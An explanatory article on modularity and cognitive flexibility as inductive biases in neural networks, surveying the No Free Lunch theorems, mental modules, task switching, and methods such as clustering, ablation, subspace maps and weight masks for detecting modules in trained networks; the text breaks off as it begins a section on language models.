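# Modularity and cognitive flexibility as inductive biases for neural networks, and whether modular sub-processes emerge

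## What do modularity, cognitive flexibility and inductive bias mean?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. For several decades researchers have asked whether such networks would learn better if they resembled human cognition in two respects. People seem to divide mental work among partly separate processes (modularity), and they move between tasks without learning each one from scratch (cognitive flexibility). Building either property into a network gives it an inductive bias, which is something in the learner, other than the training examples, that favours one generalisation over another. Designing a network with separate modules does not guarantee that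 they will take on separate jobs after training.

### Inductive bias and the No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose a network has three training examples, each a pair of numbers with a target. Addition and multiplication both fit all three.

| Inputs | Target | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 4 | (new) | 7 | 12 |

The examples don't determine the output for 3 and 4. A network that can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs will output 7, because it can fit the three rows only with both weights at one. A network that can use only the product of its inputs will output 12. Larger networks can fit the rows either way and in countless others, so their output depends on subtler factors, such as the starting weights and the training procedure.

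The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, extend this point to all learners and all problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight possible bowls. A learner finds out whether six of them are tasty and must guess about the other two, for which there are four possible combinations of answers. Whatever the learner guesses, one combination makes it right on both bowls, two make it right on one, and one makes it wrong on both. If all four count equally, every learner, including a careful statistical method, averages 50% on the unseen bowls, the same as random guessing.

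So no learner does well on every conceivable problem, and any learner that works from data alone must have some inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but reject the stronger reading, that all learning methods are equally justified. They argue that giving every possible truth the same probability amounts to assuming that the bowls already tasted carry no information about the rest. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020), who discovered the theorem, treats the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. His positive result is that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. He cautions that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to determine which learner to use.

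Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems share low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program could produce the data. Such data are rare among all possible data. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of bit strings can be compressed by k or more bits, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits, yet the real datasets they tried compressed heavily. They also rearranged tables of click and airline-delay records into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the data had no spatial structure. This suggests that one broad bias towards simplicity can serve many unrelated problems.

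Advocates of modularity sometimes cite the theorem. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) argues that no bias suits every problem, that good biases must therefore be specific to a problem, and that researchers should therefore build specialised modules instead of monolithic networks (networks not designed as separate modules). The first step is sound, but the others do not follow. The theorem requires a bias to match the problems, but one bias may match a very large family of them. A modular network also performs the same as any other learner when averaged over all conceivable problems. Whether modularity helps depends on whether the problems that networks face break into reusable parts, and only experiments can show that.

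### Modules in the mind and the brain

The modern debate about mental modules began with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists Fodor's nine marks of a module. A module deals with a narrow subject matter, runs automatically and fast, keeps its intermediate steps out of consciousness, delivers fairly simple outputs, sits in fixed neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The ninth mark, and for Fodor the most important, is informational encapsulation, which means that the module uses only its inputs and its own store of information. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them because vision does not draw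 on that knowledge.

A system needs only most of the nine marks to count as modular. Fodor thought perception and language qualified but reasoning did not, because almost anything a person knows could be relevant to what they should believe.

Evidence from brain damage gives the idea much of its appeal. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces, others lose colour vision or motion perception, and others lose complex grammar, while the rest of their cognition stays normal. This suggests that the lost ability depended on parts of the brain that the spared abilities did not need. Neuroscientists have proposed V4 as the region for colour, MT for motion, and part of the fusiform gyrus for faces.

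Researchers disagree about how far this goes. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that most cortical regions of any size take part in several kinds of task. The fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, once the textbook speech region, helps recognise and sequence actions. Imaging studies generally support overlapping networks over discrete parts. This counts against a map with one region per ability, but it is compatible with the evidence from patients, because a region can be indispensable for faces and still do other work. Critics also dispute encapsulation, citing illusions in which one sense alters another. When people watch a mouth form "ga" while a recording plays "ba", they hear "da". A defender can reply that speech perception is a single module that takes input from both senses, but that reply is harder to apply to other illusions, such as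 the one in which two beeps make a single flash look like two.

Other theorists held that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning, but this required a looser definition of "modular". Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means. The philosopher Peter Carruthers dropped encapsulation and several other criteria, and *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) based its definition on functional specialisation alone.

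Research on neural networks has mostly adopted the looser concept, in which a module is a part of a network that does one identifiable job and depends little on the other parts. This definition leaves out speed, innateness and consciousness, and its requirement of limited dependence is a weak form of encapsulation. Specialisation is the degree to which a module serves only one task or rule.

### Cognitive flexibility

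Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between tasks and take on new ones while keeping the old. Psychologists usually study the switching. In a typical experiment, as described in the editorial *Multitasking*, participants see a digit and judge either its size or whether it is odd or even. The tasks follow a fixed order, such as AABBAABB, or come in random order with a cue for each digit. People respond more slowly, and usually less accurately, just after a change of task. This difference is called the switch cost. Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) concludes that time to prepare reduces the switch cost but does not remove it. He attributes the cost partly to the time the mind needs to reconfigure itself and partly to traces of the earlier task.

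The delay caused by switching varies a good deal with the task. In *Decision-Making and Risk-Propensity Changes during and after the COVID-19 Pandemic Lockdown*, participants averaged 1,037 milliseconds when the task repeated and 1,355 when it changed, a difference of about 318 milliseconds. They were also about 77 milliseconds slower to return to a task they had just left than to one they had left longer ago, which fits the idea that switching away from a task suppresses it for a while. Adults in *Stimulus-level interference disrupts repetition benefit during task switching in middle childhood* had a delay of only 30 milliseconds, which remained even when they could prepare. Switching also slows arithmetic. In the usual Plus–Minus task, people add a number down one list, subtract it down another and alternate on a third. In *A comprehensive study of cognitive control in healthy aging*, the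 alternating block took 168 seconds on average, against 138 for the others. The gap was 12 seconds for young adults and 46 for people in their seventies.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, no cue tells the person which rule to follow. Each card shows some number of coloured shapes, and the person sorts the cards by colour, shape or number, hearing only "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without announcing it. People who keep using the old rule make perseverative errors, which are common after damage to the frontal lobes. The test therefore measures both whether a person notices that the task has changed and whether they can adapt to the change.

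A simple network that computes each answer from the current input alone keeps nothing from the previous trial, so it has no switch cost in the human sense, provided the input includes a cue. The difficulty instead arises during training, when learning a second task can overwrite the weights used for the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A flexible network must therefore first be stable, meaning that it retains old tasks after learning new ones.

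The second demand is generalisation. Lampinen, in *Flexibility in Neural Network Models*, points out that a person can play a new video game passably after a few minutes, and can then try to lose on purpose or teach the game to a friend. The game-playing networks he had in mind, from the 2010s, needed about 900 hours of play and could not cope with a change of goal. Compositional generalisation, which matters especially for modularity, is correct performance on new combinations of familiar components. For example, a learner that has seen red horses and purple guitars can pick out a purple horse. The demands of stability and generalisation can conflict, because stability is easiest when each task has its own weights, while generalisation is easiest when tasks share them.

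### Wiring and function

Salatiello defines a modular system as one with strong connections within each subsystem and weak connections between subsystems, which is structural modularity. Functional modularity means that different parts of a network perform different computations, regardless of how they are connected.

A network can have modular connections without modular functions, and vice versa. Two blocks of units with almost no connections between them may each learn part of every task. A fully connected layer may still have some units for one task and some for another after training. Functions may also be divided in a way that doesn't follow the units. If one computation uses the sum of two units' activity and another uses the difference, both units take part in both computations, but the computations need not interfere. Each then occupies its own subspace, a set of directions in the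 layer's activity. Inspecting the units one at a time would not reveal this division.

A wiring diagram therefore cannot establish functional modularity. Researchers instead use ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network's activity or weights to see which abilities get worse. They look for patterns similar to those neurologists look for in patients.

### An add-or-multiply task

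A toy task makes these ideas concrete. Two numbers, x and y, arrive with a context cue c. When c is 0 the network should add the numbers, and when c is 1 it should multiply them:

target = (1 − c)(x + y) + c·xy

In a modular solution, one module computes the sum, another computes the product, and the cue controls a gate. Gating means multiplying the activity of units or modules by a context signal so that only some affect the output. With inputs 3 and 4 and the cue for multiplication, the modules produce 7 and 12, the gate multiplies them by 0 and 1, and the output is 12. Ablating the product module breaks multiplication but leaves addition intact, and ablating the sum module does the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation.

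Training such a network can also lead to a failure called collapse. If the gate happens to favour one module early on, that module gets most of the training, improves, and is then used even more, until it handles both operations and the other module goes unused.

A monolithic solution might have a single layer of fifty units, all of which receive x, y and the cue c. The cue changes how active each unit is, and the output adds up contributions from all fifty. Perhaps no unit represents the sum or the product, and removing ten units makes both kinds of answer somewhat wrong. But "monolithic" describes only the design, so training may still produce some units that add and others that multiply, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

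Nor are separate modules and a complete blend the only possibilities, since the two operations can share work:

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

For 3 and 4, this gives (49 − 1)/4 = 12. A network could compute the sum once, output it when cued to add, and combine it with the difference when cued to multiply. The sum would then be a sub-process, a computation that the network uses as a step in one or more tasks. Ablating the sum would ruin both operations, while ablating the difference would ruin only multiplication. A researcher who expected one module per task would find no double dissociation and might conclude that the network had no parts, even though it had parts that each computed a step.

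Researchers can list the toy task's operations and their possible decompositions in advance, then compare that list with what training produced. This is an advantage over large systems such as large language models, for which nobody has a comparable list.

### Where a bias can enter

A designer who wants separate adding and multiplying modules can intervene in three places.

The most direct way to build in a modular bias is through the architecture. The designer builds two blocks and a gate, and training determines what each block does. Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio's programme of giving deep networks biases drawn from human cognition mostly works through architecture. A hard gate, which switches modules fully on or off, saves computation, but Salatiello notes that it rules out ordinary end-to-end training by gradient descent, the standard method of changing weights in small steps that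 reduce the error. A soft gate, which lets every module contribute, permits that training, but every module has to run.

The second place is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize, which is normally the error on the examples. A designer can add a penalty for every connection in use, for instance by making the objective the error plus λ times the total size of the weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A link between adding and multiplying units then lowers the objective only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

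The third is the choice of training tasks, including their variety and order. A network might be trained on addition and multiplication in alternation or one after the other, or alongside further operations that reuse the sum. This is an inductive bias in a looser sense, since tasks consist of examples, but what a network has learned from earlier tasks does bias how it learns the next one. The setting in which examples are presented can also matter. Lampinen describes an experiment in which two networks learned from the same instructions about coloured objects. One controlled an agent that walked up to the object in a simulated room, and the other chose between two objects in a still image. On combinations that were in neither network's training, such as the purple horse, the walking agent made no mistakes, while the image classifier did better than chance but fell well short of perfect.

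## How can one tell whether a trained network contains modules?

Suppose someone has trained a network to add and multiply, as in the toy task, and wants to know whether it contains an adding module and a multiplying module. They can examine its weights, record which units are active during each task, or remove parts and see which answers go wrong. Examining the weights is easiest, but removing parts gives much stronger evidence of what they do.

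### Clusters in the wiring

A network is also a graph, with units as nodes and connections as links. Researchers who study social networks have long searched for densely linked groups of nodes, and their methods work on neural networks too. The best-known score is graph modularity, Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives it as

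Q = Σ (eₖₖ − aₖ²)

The sum runs over the groups. The term eₖₖ is the fraction of all links that lie inside group k, and aₖ is the fraction of all link ends attached to its units. The term aₖ² is the fraction of links that would fall inside the group by chance if every link were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random. Each end of a link would then belong to group k with probability aₖ, so both ends would with probability aₖ². Every unit keeps the same number of links. A cruder baseline would make all links equally likely, but *Community detection in graphs* (2009) advises against it because in real networks a few nodes have far more links than the rest.

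Take four units with two links, one joining units 1 and 2 and the other joining units 3 and 4. If each linked pair is a group, each group contains half the links and half the link ends, so

Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5

No division into two groups can score higher than this. Grouping unit 1 with 3 and unit 2 with 4 leaves no links inside either group, and Q falls to −0.5. Putting all four units in one group gives 1 − 1 = 0. Researchers therefore search for the grouping with the highest Q and report that value. Adding a third link, from unit 2 to unit 3, lowers the best score to about 0.17. If that link is only a tenth as strong as the others, and links count in proportion to their strength, the score is still 0.45.

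No one can try every grouping of thousands of units. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a shortcut called spectral clustering. They put the size of every weight into a matrix A, so that Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between units i and j, and put each unit's total link strength on the diagonal of a second matrix, D. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. If each unit i receives a number uᵢ, then

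uᵀLu = Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all links. It is small when strongly linked units have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that keep this sum lowest. The first gives every unit the same number and is no help. For the four units with one weak link, the second is roughly (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), and the change of sign marks the boundary between the two pairs.

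For a real network, Filan and colleagues first divided each row of L by the unit's total link strength, which favours groups of similar size. They then took twelve eigenvectors, which gave each unit twelve coordinates, and used a standard algorithm called k-means to group units that lay close together. They scored the result by the normalised cut, or n-cut, which is the fraction of each group's link strength that leads out of the group, summed over all groups. With twelve groups it can't exceed 12, and a low value means clear clusters. Their fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so about 86% of a typical group's link strength led out of it.

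Training nearly always lowered the n-cut of these networks. But a network with a few large weights and many small ones will form clusters wherever the large weights fall. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the trained network with 50 shuffled copies. Image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, clustered better than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. But a medium-sized network trained on smaller images usually did no better than its copies, unless training had combined dropout (silencing random units at each step) with pruning (deleting the smallest weights).

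Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters are related to how a network divides its work. They placed two handwritten digits side by side in one image. In one version, both halves showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits could differ, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum, so it would benefit from processing the halves separately. Compared with networks trained on the first version, those trained on the second clustered better relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cut was no lower. The wiring is therefore weak evidence of how the work is divided.

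There are three reasons not to expect more than that from this method. It uses the size of each weight but ignores its sign, so if one unit connects to another by two paths that carry the same signal with opposite signs, the graph shows a connection even though the signals cancel. A few stray units can also distort the score. Some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights had an n-cut near zero only because small groups of units had become disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained them. Most importantly, *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* points out that functional modules can be detected only from the units' behaviour, which the graph leaves out.

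### What the units respond to

One way to include behaviour is to keep Q and change the graph. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) defines the strength of a link as the similarity between two units instead of the weight between them, so two units can belong to the same group even if they aren't connected in the network. A more common method is to identify which tasks each unit takes part in.

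The neuroscientist Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues did this in 2019 with a single recurrent network trained on twenty tasks, most of them borrowed from animal experiments. A recurrent network has a memory because its units' activity at one moment feeds back into them at the next. This one had 256 recurrent units. Its stimuli had directions around a circle, and a separate input for each task indicated the current rule. In the Go task the network had to report the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task the opposite direction. In a decision task called DM1 it had to report the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. Other tasks added a delay, a second channel of stimuli or a judgement of whether two stimuli matched. Yang and colleagues mixed the twenty tasks during training.

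To measure a unit's involvement in a task, they calculated how much its activity varied across that task's stimuli, which they called its task variance (TV). For two tasks A and B, the fractional task variance is

FTV = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

A unit that varies only in task A scores 1, one that varies only in task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. A unit with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8. For the tasks Anti and DM1, most units scored near 1 or −1, with few in between.

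Grouping the units by their variances on all twenty tasks produced about a dozen clusters. One cluster served the Anti tasks, and two served decisions, one for each stimulus channel. Another was active both in immediate decisions and in decisions where a delay separated the stimuli. Some clusters thus corresponded to sub-processes that several tasks shared, like the sum that both operations used in the arithmetic example.

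Yang and colleagues then trained 256 networks with different settings. The number of clusters depended mostly on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), is never negative and grows without limit, while tanh levels off at −1 and 1. Most networks with softplus or the similar ReLU function had more than five clusters. About 80% of networks with tanh, or with tanh cut off below zero, had two, the minimum the clustering algorithm allowed. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference.

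### Removing parts

A unit's activity can follow a task closely without contributing to the answer. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found an example in ten recurrent networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue for which to report. They used regression to find the single direction in the networks' activity that best predicted the strength of the motion, and did the same for colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its quantity, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks therefore did not need the information in that direction, or could get it from elsewhere in their activity.

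Ablation tests this dependence directly, but one ablation isn't enough. If removing some units ruins multiplication and spares addition, multiplication may just be harder, and any damage of that size might affect it first. Setting activity to zero can also push a network into a state that never occurred in training, which may disturb everything it does. A double dissociation, in which a second ablation ruins addition and spares multiplication, deals with both problems, because neither greater difficulty nor general disturbance would explain the opposite effects.

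Yang and colleagues found this pattern in two tasks that required the network to attend to one channel of stimuli and ignore the other. They used FTV to sort the units into a group for each task and a shared group. Silencing either task's group ruined that task but left the other decision tasks intact, while silencing the shared group damaged every decision task. The network therefore had a separate module for selecting the relevant channel in each task and a common module for making the decision. A map of selectivity alone could only have suggested this structure.

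Saha and colleagues turn the pattern into a number, the double dissociation index (DDI). Each of two ablations has a target task, whose accuracy should fall, and another task, whose accuracy should not:

DDI = max(0, smaller target drop − larger off-target drop)

The motion and colour networks were about 87% accurate on both tasks before ablation. The table shows their average accuracy after the researchers removed the part they identified for each task. The method for finding these parts is below.

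| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The target drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the off-target drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The scale runs to 1, but the highest index this network could reach is about 0.37. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time, and a network that starts at 87% can lose only about 37 points before it is guessing.

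Researchers can also ablate weights instead of activity by training a mask that keeps only the weights a task needs. They can use attribution patching to estimate the effects of many interventions at once.

### Modules that do not line up with units

All the tests on units assume that a module is a set of units, so they miss the case in which two computations use the sum and the difference of the same units. Suppose a network computes a for one task and b for another, and stores them in two neurons as follows:

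n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2

If the two quantities vary equally, each neuron has an FTV of 0, and ablating either neuron impairs performance on both tasks. For instance, with a = 3 and b = 1, the network should recover 3 and 1, but without n₁ it recovers 1 and −1.

Now rotate the axes by using the sum and difference of the neurons as new coordinates:

(n₁ + n₂)/√2 = a and (n₁ − n₂)/√2 = b

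Each coordinate now carries one quantity. Setting the first to zero and rotating back removes a and leaves b at exactly 1. The two computations were already separate before the rotation, but in subspaces that weren't aligned with individual neurons. Yang and colleagues found that applying a random rotation to their network's activity, which loses no information, clearly changed the distribution of FTV.

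Rotating the axes doesn't always separate a and b. If n₁ = a + b and n₂ = b, the directions in which a and b change the activity are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation can't make them perpendicular. Subtraction still separates a from b, since a = n₁ − n₂, but it stretches some directions and squeezes others.

Saha and colleagues use these distinctions to define three levels of modularity. A network has unit-level modularity if two computations use separate sets of neurons, so a researcher can separate them just by sorting the neurons into groups. It has orthogonal modularity if some rotation separates the computations, and linear modularity if some invertible linear map does. Each level includes the one before it, because regrouping neurons is a special case of rotation and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map.

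They limit how much the linear map may distort the activity, because two computations that only an extreme map can separate are barely separate. They measure this distortion by the map's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and the subtraction above has one of about 2.6. If n₂ were only b/100, separating the quantities would require a condition number of about 200, and the map would magnify any noise in n₂ a hundredfold.

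Subspaces are also a natural way to describe brain activity. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces of neural activity carried task information in more than one of them. Other studies compare subspaces by the angles between them. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed twenty networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, but the subspace for the fifth, which presented its options in sequence and needed memory, was nearly perpendicular to the others. Angles describe only the network's activity, so only ablation can show whether the network depends on the separation.

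### Searching for subspaces and ablating them

In the first of its two stages, the method of Saha and colleagues learns a matrix T that turns a layer's activity h into new coordinates, z = Th, and divides these into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual for everything else. For recurrent networks, they train T together with two simple readouts, one that must answer task A correctly from the first block alone and one that must answer task B correctly from the second block alone. Training minimises the errors of both readouts, plus a term that keeps T a regrouping, a rotation or a linear map of limited distortion. This objective requires each block to be sufficient for its own task but allows it to be useful for the other, so it doesn't guarantee a double dissociation.

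The second stage is ablation. At every time step they convert the activity to the new coordinates, set one block to zero, convert back and let the network continue. They then measure accuracy on 500 new trials per task.

They applied this to networks trained on eleven of Yang's tasks, with over 95% accuracy on each. They mainly compared Anti and DM1, which share no computation. In softplus networks, 74% of units had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with only 30% in tanh networks. The index values were as follows.

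| How the parts were found | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting units by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus networks divide the two tasks between different units, as Yang and colleagues had found. In tanh networks, ablating the units most specialised for one task harmed the other task just as much. Even a learned search for the best grouping of units reached only 0.08. In the same networks, a rotation revealed a substantial separation, and a linear map revealed a little more. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, a study of activity patterns reused across tasks, had already raised the possibility of structure that does not align with individual units.

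The motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, were harder to separate. Neither regrouping nor rotation gave an index much above zero at any subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. A linear map with 15 dimensions for each task gave the index of 0.28 in the example above. Removing the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so the networks also relied on something outside the two modules, either a shared computation or spare copies of the same information.

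Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map can't score below the best rotation. Yet softplus networks scored 0.70 with a linear map and 0.73 with a rotation. The search therefore doesn't always find the best map, and a low score is weak evidence that no modules exist. The 0.47 for tanh, meanwhile, matches the highest score among all the subspace sizes and distortion limits that Saha and colleagues tried. During training they also kept whichever version of the map did best on a rough measure of dissociation. The final ablations used new trials, but this selection probably still raises the scores somewhat. It is unlikely to account for the whole rise from 0.00 to 0.47.

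### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues had no pair of tasks with simple right answers for pretrained image and language models, so they used a different objective and test. They redrew each of 800 photographs in the style of 800 paintings. They then trained the map to place the same scene in two styles close together in a content subspace, and different scenes in one style close together in a style subspace. The test set had 100 new scenes in each of 100 new styles. For each test image, they found the nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its content or style.

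In Swin Base, an image classifier, regrouping the units barely separated style from content. Neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. This ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other image models followed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family of image classifiers, all the ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map.

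For language, the two properties were syntax and meaning. Saha and colleagues trained the map on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases, with a further sentence for each that kept its grammatical pattern but changed its words, and tested on 627 other sentences. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the three models at 1.5 billion parameters, they measured how much better the appropriate subspace was than the other at retrieving the right kind of sentence as the single nearest neighbour. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means that the wrong subspace never succeeded. Regrouping units scored 0 for both properties, while a linear map scored 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning. The result for meaning is less convincing because paraphrases often share words, so a subspace might match sentences by vocabulary. All three models are also very small by current standards.

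Saha and colleagues also used the subspaces to predict human brain scans. The style subspace predicted activity better in early visual areas, and the content subspace did better in higher areas involved in recognising objects. This suggests that the split matches a real difference between kinds of visual information, but it does not show whether the image model uses the two kinds separately.

The retrieval tests have the same limitation. They show that a linear map can separate two kinds of information in a layer, but not that later layers rely on them separately. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the content subspace to see whether the model loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge texture. Until someone does this, the evidence for modules in these models is weaker than it is for the recurrent networks.

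### Would a flexible enough map find modules anywhere?

Because linear maps are flexible, the method could create the modules it reports. This concern is partly justified if modules are judged only by the information they contain. If one weighted sum of the units gives property A and an independent weighted sum gives property B, an invertible map can always put the two sums in separate coordinates. Nearly any two properties that a layer represents this way will then look separable, provided that the limit on distortion is loose enough. Ablation is a stricter test because the network has to keep working with one block missing. The double dissociation fails if the network holds the same information elsewhere or uses the block for both tasks.

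As a control in the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts in different directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, against 0.261 for the learned ones. New maps trained on shuffled answers had an index of 0.010. These controls rule out distortion alone as the cause of a dissociation, but they are fairly easy to pass, because a random map has little chance of finding the relevant directions and shuffled answers leave nothing to learn.

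Pairs of tasks that do share a computation provided a better control. DM1, its delayed version, and a version in which the network must ignore one channel all require comparing two stimuli. The networks performed every task well and the method had correct answers to learn from, but it still failed. Across all settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. As with the shared sum in the arithmetic example, these low scores don't mean that the networks have no parts.

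The image models passed similar checks. With shuffled labels for content and style, the ratios for Swin Base stayed close to 1. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate the content of digit images from the category of the digit, which should be impossible because the content determines the digit. The method failed to separate them but again separated content from style.

A remaining doubt is how much the maps distort the activity. In some settings for the image models, the condition number reached about 10,000, while a condition number of 200 magnified noise a hundredfold in the two-neuron example. Saha and colleagues report that most maps stayed well below the values at which such calculations break down, and that the separation appeared across a wide range of condition numbers. Still, a separation that needs a highly distorting map is much less useful than one that needs only a rotation,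 because small errors in the activity could obscure one of the two parts.

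## Do modules form when nothing in the design asks for them?

To tell whether a design choice made a network modular, we need to know how modular an ordinary network would have been. Yang and colleagues' recurrent networks had no built-in modules, but they developed separate groups of units for separate tasks. Other researchers have looked for such divisions in small arithmetic networks, image classifiers and large language models, and have usually found that different jobs rely on partly different weights or neurons. Modular design also involves reusing the same part wherever a job recurs, and small networks are much worse at this.

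### Masks over frozen weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules among weights instead of units, because two computations can pass through the same unit and still use different weights. They trained a network on a full task, froze its weights, and searched for a small set of weights that could do one sub-task on its own.

The search learns a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep. Each weight i gets an adjustable number lᵢ, and the probability of keeping that weight is 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. At each step the procedure draws a random mask, deletes the weights marked zero and measures the error on the sub-task. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce

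error on the sub-task + α Σ lᵢ

The second term pushes every lᵢ down, so a weight is kept only if removing it would raise the error by more than an amount set by the constant α. At the end, the weights with a probability above one half form the module. A mask can delete weights but can't rescale them, which reduces the risk that the search builds a new solution instead of finding the one the network already uses.

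Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights each time it performs the same function (module reuse).

The test for specialisation used a task much like the add-or-multiply example. The network received two two-digit numbers and a cue to add or multiply them, and it output the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, which favours sharing. The masks for the two operations still overlapped less in the hidden layers than at the input and output, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. A feedforward network (one without a memory) that had only its addition weights tended to add even when the cue was for multiplication. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably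 more entangled.

To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues gave a network four numbers and had it output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights to add both pairs. The table shows accuracy with only the weights from the first sum's mask, and then with all the other weights.

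| | First sum's weights only | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, first sum | 100% | 20% |
| Feedforward, second sum | 1% | 94% |
| LSTM, first sum | 100% | 2% |
| LSTM, second sum | 1% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The networks had learned addition twice, in two nearly independent places. Masks for the second sum gave the reverse result, which completes a double dissociation between two parts that do the same thing. So a double dissociation is good evidence that two abilities depend on different parts, but those parts may perform the same computation.

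The same waste appeared when a network learned a series of tasks. Each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed order, so a new first layer could undo the scrambling and the later layers could stay the same. Csordás and colleagues retrained the first layer for every task and froze the weights that earlier tasks had used. The later layers still used mostly new weights for each task until none were left. The researchers could force these layers to share weights by starting the search with a strong preference for old ones, but this requires the designer to know in advance what the tasks have in common.

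Their explanation is that ordinary weights have to move and transform information at the same time. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send the two results to different outputs. Standard training has no particular tendency to find this arrangement.

A lack of reuse should also hurt compositional generalisation. Csordás and colleagues tested this with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions. They first trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs appeared in combinations. If a network had one general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept that rule, and the network should still have translated "jump twice" correctly. Instead, accuracy on the jump combinations fell sharply, and in the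 LSTM the mask deleted almost half of the output weights for the jump action. They conclude that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations. That is plausible, but the penalty also deletes weights that are merely redundant on the subset, so the experiment may make the network look less compositional than it was.

The result was cleaner in image classifiers, where deleting the weights that only one class needed cut accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. With the aeroplane weights deleted, the classifiers often labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) recounts a much larger division that Katharina Dobs and colleagues found in 2022. Convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) that learned to recognise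 both faces and objects split into one subnetwork for each.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues looked for modules in large language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment in enormous collections of text. They studied six openly available models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. None was designed with modules for particular kinds of thinking.

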